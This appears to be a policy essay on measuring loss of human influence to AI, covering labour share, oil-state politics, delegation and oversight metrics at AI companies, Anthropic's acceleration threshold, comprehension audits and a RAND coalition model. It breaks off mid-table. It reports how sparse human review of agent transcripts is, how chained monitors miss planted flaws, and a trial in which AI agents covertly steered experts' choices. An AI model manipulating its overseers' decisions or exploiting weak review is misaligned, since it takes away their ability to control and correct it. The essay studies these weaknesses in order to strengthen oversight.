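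The arithmetic of the latest fall is simple. The labour share equals real hourly pay divided by output per hour:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours}}{\text{price} \times \text{output}} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} / \text{price}}{\text{output} / \text{hours}}$$

The labour share falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity rose 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay 0.7 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That gap would lower a labour share of 53.6 per cent to roughly 52.7 per cent. The estimate is rough because the bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, whereas the labour share depends on the prices that businesses charge. Profits grew faster than pay, rising by $206 billion in the third quarter after $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second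 Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

AI may have caused some of the recent productivity growth, but the overall rate is not unusual. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. The third quarter's annualised rate of 4.9 per cent was the highest since 2020, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

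Employment data give a stronger hint. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, so layoff counts would not include them. RAISE US has a stake in the findings, since its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

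The estimate depends on the assumed trend. If the growth of 2005–2019 had continued to the present, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. If underlying growth had been half a percentage point a year lower after 2019, the expected number would be about 32.2 million and the gap would shrink to about 350,000. The report names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes of the gap.

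Its figures on entry-level jobs are better evidence of an AI effect because they compare industries that use AI widely with the broader economy. In those industries, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. However, technology companies hired unusually many people in 2021 and 2022, which raises the average and makes their recent figures look weaker.

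Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, find almost the reverse pattern, with lower pay growth but no detectable effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others. The two results could both be right, since the job estimate covers only white-collar work and runs into 2026. But the wage effect was largest for low-paid service workers and absent for top earners, which is odd if AI caused it. Pay for low-wage workers had risen exceptionally fast after the pandemic, and the end of that surge might produce the same pattern.

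Edlich and Slok estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year, which they call a conservative lower bound. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point of the labour share. The true loss would have to be more than ten times their estimate for AI to account for even a one-point fall. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, also sees "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but he warns that AI may already be replacing younger workers in some sectors.

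So the record low in the labour share mostly reflects forces that predate AI. AI could still push the share lower quickly, and researchers would be more likely to catch that early by comparing industries that adopted AI at different times than by watching the national figure.

### What oil states show

Oil brings a government money that most of its citizens did not work to produce. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a rentier state. If governments become less responsive once they stop needing their citizens' work and taxes, the effect should be visible in rentier states.

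Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that exported more oil were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income, religion and earlier regime. He found at least some support for three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens demands for a say. It also pays for stronger security forces. Growth from oil draws fewer people into the industrial and office jobs that tend to make them politically assertive.

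Differences in government between countries with and without oil may have other causes, however. Saudi Arabia has oil and an absolute monarchy, but it might have had the monarchy without the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data that go back as far as 1800 and often cover the years before a country's first oil boom. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, compared both with their own past and with neighbours without such resources. Some results suggested a small benefit to democracy.

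Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) by reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data. They accepted that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s but found a pronounced effect from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, after which the money went to the rulers. Assuming one constant relationship over 200 years would average the two periods together and hide the change.

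The reply is persuasive about the timing, and it fits the mechanism that matters for AI, since a government's incentives should change when it receives the money rather than when drilling starts. It is less conclusive about cause, because many things changed around 1980 and a wave of democratisation elsewhere made the remaining autocracies stand out.

Norway and the Gulf monarchies fit a narrower claim, that resource revenue hinders democracy mainly where it arrives before strong elected institutions. When companies found large oil fields off Norway in 1969, the country had had a constitution since 1814 and votes for all adults since 1913. It kept taxing wages, and it now saves its oil revenue in a public fund. Under a fiscal rule from 2001, governments aim to spend only about the fund's expected real return. The Gulf's ruling families received oil money before their countries had strong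 elected institutions, and they have not needed a general tax on wages. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark found a similar asymmetry in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), using data on 166 countries. Greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

This is moderately good news for today's democracies, because it suggests that elections can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens' work, at least when they are well established first. But there are few cases like Norway, and Norwegians still do most of the work that keeps the country running. Every oil state can use its revenue to pay a police force, but it still needs people to serve in it, and that need is a check on the government. AI might both generate the revenue and do the policing, in which case even a democracy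 would lose that check.

The Gulf also provides some evidence against the idea that governments neglect people whose work they do not need. Gulf citizens receive free health care and schooling and often a government job, though foreigners do most of the work in the private sector. These workers are indispensable as a group but have very little political influence, because an employer can replace any one of them and the state can send them home. The region is therefore better evidence that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, than that they will lose their living standards.

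None of this research identifies a threshold. In Ross's 2001 results, even modest oil exports do harm, and each further increase does less harm than the last. Andersen and Ross found a break around 1980, not at a particular level of oil income. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross counts a country as a petroleum producer if its oil and gas bring in at least $100 per person a year, but he uses this cut-off only to classify countries. If AI profits worked like oil revenue, the early steps away from taxing human work might matter most, and waiting for a sharp drop would be a mistake.

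### Two countries with the same labour share

Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, each have a national income of 100 billion dollars, half of which goes to workers.

| Billions of dollars | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for human work | 50 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 50 |
| Capital income of the poorer 90% of households | 30 | 5 |
| State revenue | 30 | 30 |
| Revenue from taxes on work | 20 | 3 |
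| Revenue from a few AI companies | 2 | 24 |

If a strike stopped half of all paid work for a year, Arden's government would lose 10 billion, a third of its revenue, and Belmar's would lose 1.5 billion, or 5 per cent, ignoring everything else the strike would disrupt. If the AI companies threatened to leave instead, Arden would stand to lose 7 per cent of its revenue and Belmar 80 per cent. Belmar's finance minister would therefore probably respond to the AI companies before the workers.

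A further fall in the labour share would also affect the two countries differently. If the share drops from 50 to 40 per cent and total income stays the same, 10 billion moves from pay to the owners of capital in each country. If ownership is unchanged, the poorer nine-tenths of households get back 6 billion of this as owners in Arden and 1 billion in Belmar.

The labour share does not distinguish between these countries, so on its own it fails the most important test for a control variable, which is whether it tracks influence. Real data from Norway show the same defect. The country's labour share fell steeply in 2022, when soaring gas prices raised export income and so total income, but voters did not lose influence that year. The measure does better on practical grounds, because statistical offices publish it every quarter and a government would struggle to fake it for long.

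### Alternatives to the labour share

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from both labour and capital. But GDP values things at their price, so this share can understate how much people depend on AI. If a law firm replaces $10 million of human work with an AI service that costs $1 million, AI's contribution appears as $1 million. If competition then halves the price, AI's share falls even though it does the same work. Electricity makes up only a few per cent of GDP in rich countries, but almost nothing runs without it. In Barr's hopeful scenario, AI becomes a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, and its share of GDP could be tiny even if people depended on it for everything. A high share would more likely show that a few companies can charge a great deal, which is worth knowing but is a different problem from dependence.

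The share of state revenue from taxes on work comes closer to measuring the mechanism, and it is the only alternative that the oil research directly addresses. Treasuries already publish most of the data it requires. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. But income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, and people pay sales taxes partly out of their wages. Governments also change their tax mix for reasons unrelated to their need for workers. A country that cut payroll taxes and taxed carbon instead would appear to need its workers less, even though it had only made them cheaper to hire. Tracking how much revenue comes from the ten largest corporate taxpayers would help to distinguish that country from Belmar.

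Household ownership of capital shows who would still have an income if work stopped paying. In the United States, the bottom half of households hold less than 3 per cent of wealth and the top tenth hold 59 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). If all income came from capital and matched each household's share of wealth, the bottom half would receive less than 3 per cent of national income. Ownership is a weaker measure of influence, because fund managers usually cast the votes attached to people's pension savings, and some technology founders hold special shares that outvote everyone else's. A country could therefore spread share ownership widely without giving the new owners any say in what the companies do.

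Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much AI systems spend without human approval. This would measure control over money directly, but nobody publishes the figure, and it depends on what counts as approval. A manager who gives a purchasing agent a monthly budget has approved the total but not the individual purchases. A simple total would also mostly measure share trading, because computer programs already trade enormous sums without a person confirming each order. A more useful figure might be how much money AI systems can commit before a person can reverse the transaction. Banks and payment companies could record this for their own customers, and it would rise before the labour share moved, because a company can hand over its purchasing long before it dismisses its staff.

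### Owners, voters and recipients

People who lose their importance as workers could still keep some of their influence. They could own shares in the companies that use AI, vote for governments that tax those companies, and live on the transfers those taxes fund. Pensioners already do much of this, and courts protect their savings.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that taxing AI to pay everyone an income shifts the burden onto the state. People now have some influence over the state through their work and taxes, and over the economy through their wages. Under this arrangement, both kinds of influence would depend on the state continuing to act in people's interest. People would lose their economic leverage over the government, which would gain leverage over them by controlling their income. Owning property would not solve the problem, because property is worth only what the law will protect.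 Britain's landed aristocracy kept its estates as industry overtook farming, but in 1909 its members in the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed land. Two years later, Parliament removed the Lords' power to block budgets. Rising death duties then helped to break up many of the estates.

The aristocrats lost to other people with votes, which most would now call progress, but the example still shows that a group can keep its property for decades after its economic importance fades, then lose the political means of defending it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest against plans that rely on transfers alone, and weaker against plans that combine broad ownership with secure voting rights. Ownership and voting rights could help protect each other, as Norway's oil fund and elections have so far.

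Alaska has tried something close to a transfer paid from machine income. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, ruling that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like other spending. The cut angered voters and became a central issue in the next election, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising full payments, but the legislature still sets the amount. Most Alaskans could fall back on wages. People who lived entirely on such a dividend would have had far more to lose, and they could not have put pressure on the government by withholding their work.

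## Delegated decisions inside AI companies

A measure of delegation should give an earlier warning of disempowerment than the labour share. Delegation means letting an AI system carry out, review or decide something that a person used to. Nobody counts it in most of the economy. The main exception is AI companies, which delegate more than other organisations, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how much. These two companies are unusual and don't represent society as a whole, but their figures show which measures stay informative as delegation increases.

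### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collect these figures for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They separate the delegation of work from the delegation of review and of decisions:

| What people delegate | Examples | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing research code, preparing training data | Claude, its AI model, writes over 90% of merged code | 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday |
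| Review | Watching AI agents for harmful behaviour, checking their results | People review about 50 transcripts a week, 0.0001% of the total or less | 0.001–0.01% of coding sessions reach a person |
| Decisions | Choosing research directions, approving a training run or a release | People set the overall direction and give final approval | People set the overall direction and give final approval |

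Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

Anthropic also rates its research work on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Anthropic puts more than 90 per cent of its AI research at "AI collaborates" or higher. AI led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

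The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is the most informative of these figures because it concerns who steers the work. But it is Anthropic's own estimate and relies on ratings by its own models, and the line between collaborating and leading is blurry. If Anthropic drew that line in the same place both times, the rise is more reliable than either percentage.

AI companies delegate decisions to AI less than any other part of their work. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues see early signs of change. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

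### Why companies automate the work and keep the decisions

Companies automate research mainly to go faster, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. The incentive grows as automation proceeds. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up of a process when AI makes a share $p$ of it $s$ times faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a project would take people 100 days and AI does its part almost instantly, the project runs five times faster when people still do 20 days of the work, ten times faster when they do ten, and twenty times faster when they do five. As AI takes over more of the work, human involvement that added little delay at the start eventually accounts for almost all of the time the project takes.

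Waiting for people already slows AI work at Anthropic. Its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so removing every wait could make them up to five times faster. Human code review has become the new bottleneck there, according to The Decoder. Competition adds to the pressure to reduce these delays. AI companies expect an early lead to last once models help to build their successors, so a company that slowed down alone would risk losing its place. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up.

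The companies keep the highest decisions with people for two reasons. The first is that AI has had weaker research judgement. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, so this reason is quickly weakening.

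The other reason is safety. No company can yet guarantee that its models pursue the goals it intends, and a bad decision about what to research or release is harder to spot than a bug and may be harder to reverse. OpenAI warns that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". This concern remains as models improve, though a company under pressure may give it less weight.

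Even if humans continue to set the direction, most people could have no say in it. In Anthropic's middle scenario for the future, people still set the direction, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A few dozen people might make all the final decisions, and the human share of those decisions would still be 100 per cent.

### How little agent activity people review

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, the records of what its agents do. Pistillo and colleagues work it out from two figures that the company does publish. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and they flag one or two in every thousand. The weekly total is therefore:

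$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}$$

People review about 50 of these, which is between 0.00005 and 0.0001 per cent, or one transcript in every one or two million.

The calculation assumes that the number of flags and the flagging rate, which come from different Anthropic publications, describe the same monitors over a similar period. It covers only the company's most-used internal platform, and it counts all transcripts equally, whether an agent corrected a typo or rewrote part of a training system.

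The result includes only reviews by people whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour. It leaves out, for example, an engineer who asks Claude for code and reads it before using it. People therefore see far more than a millionth of what the agents do, but nobody has published how much more.

OpenAI's percentage is 10 to 200 times higher than Anthropic's, but the gap may mean little. OpenAI's figure counts coding sessions that its monitors passed on for review, and the two companies may divide their agents' work into sessions differently. A company could raise its percentage without reviewing more work by running fewer, longer sessions.

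A minimum percentage would also be a poor limit because it would require a great deal of reading, mostly about harmless routine work. Reading 1 per cent of 75 million transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, would take 125,000 hours, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. How the 50 transcripts reach a person matters more. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, and about one in 2,000 gets through. Fifty reviews may be enough if the filters reliably pick out the most serious cases, but 5,000 might not help if the filters miss them.

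### Code counts near their ceiling

The share of code that AI writes was a useful measure of delegation for a few years. It stood at 80 per cent at Anthropic in June 2026 and passed 90 per cent by the autumn. It is now a saturated metric, too close to its maximum to register further change. If Anthropic let Claude choose experiments as well as code them, the code share would hardly move. The share of work at "AI collaborates" or higher, also above 90 per cent, has the same problem. The share of work that AI leads still has room to rise for now.

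Counting the amount of code avoids the ceiling but does not measure influence any better. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. By Amdahl's law, making coding eight times faster would let a researcher get 1.8 times as much done if coding took half of their time, and 3.3 times as much if it took four-fifths. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

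Ratios of AI effort to human effort will also keep growing whatever people decide. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. People chose the problem, but a single project of this size can dominate any comparison between hours of human and AI work.

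### Measuring the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) starts from the consequences of delegation. It defines an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It treats the capacity for oversight separately, because a company may have the staff and tools to check something and still choose not to.

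Suppose a team's AI makes 40 important changes a week. The team has time to check 30 but checks only 20, leaving a gap of 20 unchecked changes. A year later, the AI makes 200 important changes a week. With better tools, the team could check 120, but it checks 100, leaving a gap of 100. Both the number of checks and the gap have grown fivefold, so a company that reported only the number of checks would appear to be improving.

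More delegation does not have to widen the gap. AI may come to make fewer errors than people do, it leaves detailed logs, and it can help with the checking. Chan and colleagues therefore do not assume that automation weakens oversight. They propose 14 metrics to find out, some of which simply track how good AI is at research or how much computing power a given result takes. The ones closest to human influence are these:

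| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How staff used AI each time they made such a decision | Staff may not notice how far AI shaped their view |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent checking work, directing it or doing it | Long hours of checking may still be careless, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Approval may be a formality |
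| Defects by level of review | Share of AI output that turns out to be faulty, with more and less human checking | Results come late and omit faults that nobody finds |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Changes in chip prices or salaries also move it |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start by measuring decisions, time and permissions, the oversight metrics that are easiest to collect. Governments could gather sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals.

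Staff surveys need particular care. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey gave little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Pistillo and colleagues add their own candidates, aimed at the review and decisions that people have not yet fully handed over:

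- the automation level of each type of task, with a warning when AI leads every task in a line of research;
- the computing power that AI agents can spend on experiments without asking;
- the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers;
- the time from an agent's action to a person's review and repair of any problem;
- a list of decisions reserved for people, with a description of any case in which AI made one anyway;
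- the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people reject when making those decisions.

The warning in the first item matters because an average can hide a line of research that AI leads entirely. If a company has ten equally large lines of research, and AI leads 18 per cent of the work in nine of them and all of it in the tenth, the average is about 26 per cent, the same as Anthropic's figure. Anthropic publishes only the overall shares. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November that companies be required to report automation levels.

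Review time shows where the human part of the process is slow. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Almost all of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. If an incident produced 5,000 alarms that needed human review, a team handling 50 a week would take nearly two years to clear them, although it could presumably work faster in an emergency.

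Apollo Research has some stake in these proposals, because it already tests AI monitors from both companies and recommends that outsiders check what companies report. The measures are still worth considering on their merits, especially the two that use planted flaws.

### Testing the people who approve

One way to test for rubber-stamping is to plant flaws in the work that people are asked to approve. This comes closer to measuring influence than any count of AI output does, because it shows whether human approval changes what a company builds.

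Safety regulators already use such tests in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice them. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents only the regulator knows. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors in a similar way, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not run extensive evaluations of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

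Testing the whole chain of checks can show a much lower detection rate than testing each part separately. Suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of planted flaws, a filter passes on 90 per cent of those, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the flaws that reach them. Together they catch only 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent, of the planted flaws.

Human judgement is a weak check when AI prepares the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which experts made research decisions with help from AI agents. Without the experts' knowledge, each agent had instructions to favour a particular option, and the experts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure needs to be compared with choices made without the agent's influence. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust counts of human approvals as a measure of human control.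 *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, describes a similar problem in ordinary companies, where a manager may have the right to decide while a better-informed subordinate settles most questions in practice.

A list of decisions reserved for humans is only a start. RAND, a research organisation, has gone further by proposing minimum levels of human participation, but a person can take part in a decision without influencing it. Planting flawed proposals and checking whether people reject them would show whether their participation affects decisions.

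Testing reviewers with planted flawed cases works better for routine review than for the largest decisions. If testers added five flawed cases a week to a team's 50 weekly reviews, they would have 260 results after a year. A catch rate of 80 per cent would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But a company might make only 20 decisions a year about major training runs and releases. With two planted proposals among them, the rejection rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Staff would also have to learn that a proposal was planted before anyone acted on it.

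People tend to be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they usually perform. A good score can also decline later if reviewers lose the skills they rely on, though repeated tests would at least detect this.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

None of these measures has a limit yet, but Anthropic has set one for a related quantity. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This "threshold" is a boundary, meaning a chosen limit, because no evidence shows that anything changes abruptly there.

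The version of the policy in force in mid-2025 defined the acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. It measured progress by effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year on average, so the acceleration meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. The threshold applied if the company observed or expected the acceleration.

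In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still used a factor of two as a benchmark, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The confidential version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Describing the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate for that estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

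METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, without payment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this:

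| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that was. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress attributable to AI. If speed rose from 1 to 1.9, 80 per cent of the increase would be 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speed of about 1.7, below the threshold of two. But AI was already helping researchers in 2024 and 2025. If it had made them 20 per cent faster then, the speed compared with having no AI would be 1.2 × 1.72, or just over two. Whether Anthropic had observably crossed the threshold therefore depends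 on the choice of baseline as well as on the data.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed.

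Outsiders cannot check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. It let METR disclose the redactions and state its overall conclusions freely. The secrecy is understandable, since publishing the methods could speed up the race that the threshold is meant to guard against. But public data are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when internal models were included.

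On 2 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing ahead of its stock market listing that it might soon meet the definition. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Including expectations makes the boundary more useful, because a limit that required proof would take effect late. It also makes the company's decision harder to challenge, because the decision depends on a private forecast.

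If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR says it may have, the announcement came almost four months later. Progress at twice the old speed would cover in that time what used to take nearly eight months.

The public consequences have been modest. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so reaching the threshold does not commit it to stop. In its filing of 2 November, the company said it was considering human review and approval of certain decisions as AI took on more of its research, but did not specify which decisions. Such a requirement would turn a limit on speed into some protection for human influence, if the reviewers can and do reject decisions.

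The threshold measures a company's pace, not people's influence. A company could double its pace with people still choosing every experiment, and it could also delegate all those choices to AI without speeding up. Speed affects influence indirectly, because people have less time to understand each change before the next one.

The speed of progress is also hard to predict from quantities that are easier to measure. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain in staff productivity about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of around 40 times and strongly disputes the estimate. It guesses that making human researchers about five times faster would be enough, and it interprets a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project as implying about eight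 times. METR's later estimate is more consistent with the lower figures, unless staff productivity rose enormously in the meantime. A limit on staff productivity based on Anthropic's estimate would have been far too high.

### A gate that tests understanding

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on productivity, automation and human intervention without saying what values would trigger limits. It adds that the metrics from Chan and colleagues also don't specify how much automation is too much. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is a partial exception, but it applies to the pace of research, not the quality of oversight.

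Their proposal, published in October, is to make human understanding a condition for continuing. An independent auditor picks a meaningful research contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. The contribution may consist of hundreds of separate agent runs. The people responsible for it then explain it to the auditor without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

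The team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was carried out. It must also know the main findings and their analysis well. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do so. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each important part.

If the team fails, it stops developing the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. Teams can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adopts further safeguards. Unlike the published metrics, this scheme sets a boundary and specifies what happens when a team crosses it.

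The audits would fill a gap, because the definition of AI "leading" a task requires the person in charge to supervise and approve the output but not to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who hardly looks at raw code any more. They also find that in leading open-source AI projects, reviewers write fewer comments per line of code as output grows. That is weaker evidence, because AI may write longer code or code that needs fewer comments.

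Sampling would keep the cost down, but it reliably catches only widespread problems. If a company's staff do not understand 10 per cent of its contributions, 20 random audits have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At 2 per cent, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Auditors could improve on this by concentrating on the contributions that would do the most damage if they went wrong.

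An audit is also harder to game than a quota for human approval. To pass, a company's staff would have to study the work until they could answer questions about it, which is mostly what the auditors want them to do.

In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher worries that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. This objection also applies to audits. A team might perfectly explain an experiment that AI chose, designed and recommended, yet have had no real part in those choices. A company would need to combine audits with reserved decisions and planted proposals to find out whether its staff can change the direction of research as well as explain it.

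Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to work inside the companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a company will grant that kind of access but may insist on controlling what the public learns. Pausing a contribution would be a greater burden on a company than admitting METR was. If only one company adopted the audits, its rivals would gain time whenever it failed one and had to pause, so the requirement would probably last only if a regulator applied it to every company.

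## Counting who can decide: RAND's model of coalitions

When a group decides by a written rule, anyone can work out which members could settle a question and at what point AI would take that power from people. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by RAND, bases its measures on this idea. Its model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision.

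### Coalitions that can settle a decision

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any group of three or more is decisive. There are 16 such groups, but only the ten with exactly three members are minimal.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things over time:

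- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how widely the power to settle matters is spread;
- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few members can settle a matter;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Its members can settle anything if they all agree, and nothing can be settled unless all of them agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a matching arrangement, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard called a liberum veto oligarchy. A dictatorship is an oligarchy of this kind with one member.

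The number of minimal coalitions is informative about whether AI has taken over only together with their composition. The end state has a single minimal coalition, but so does a group of five people who must agree unanimously. If AI systems held all five seats on a committee that votes by majority, people would have no say, but the committee would still have ten minimal coalitions.

### Replacing a committee member by member

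Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a say in them, and agenda control lets AI systems shape which options people see. Replacing a committee member with an AI combines disenfranchisement and enfranchisement.

The following example is invented and does not come from the RAND report. A committee of five people decides by majority and replaces its members with AI systems one at a time:

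| AI members | Human share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
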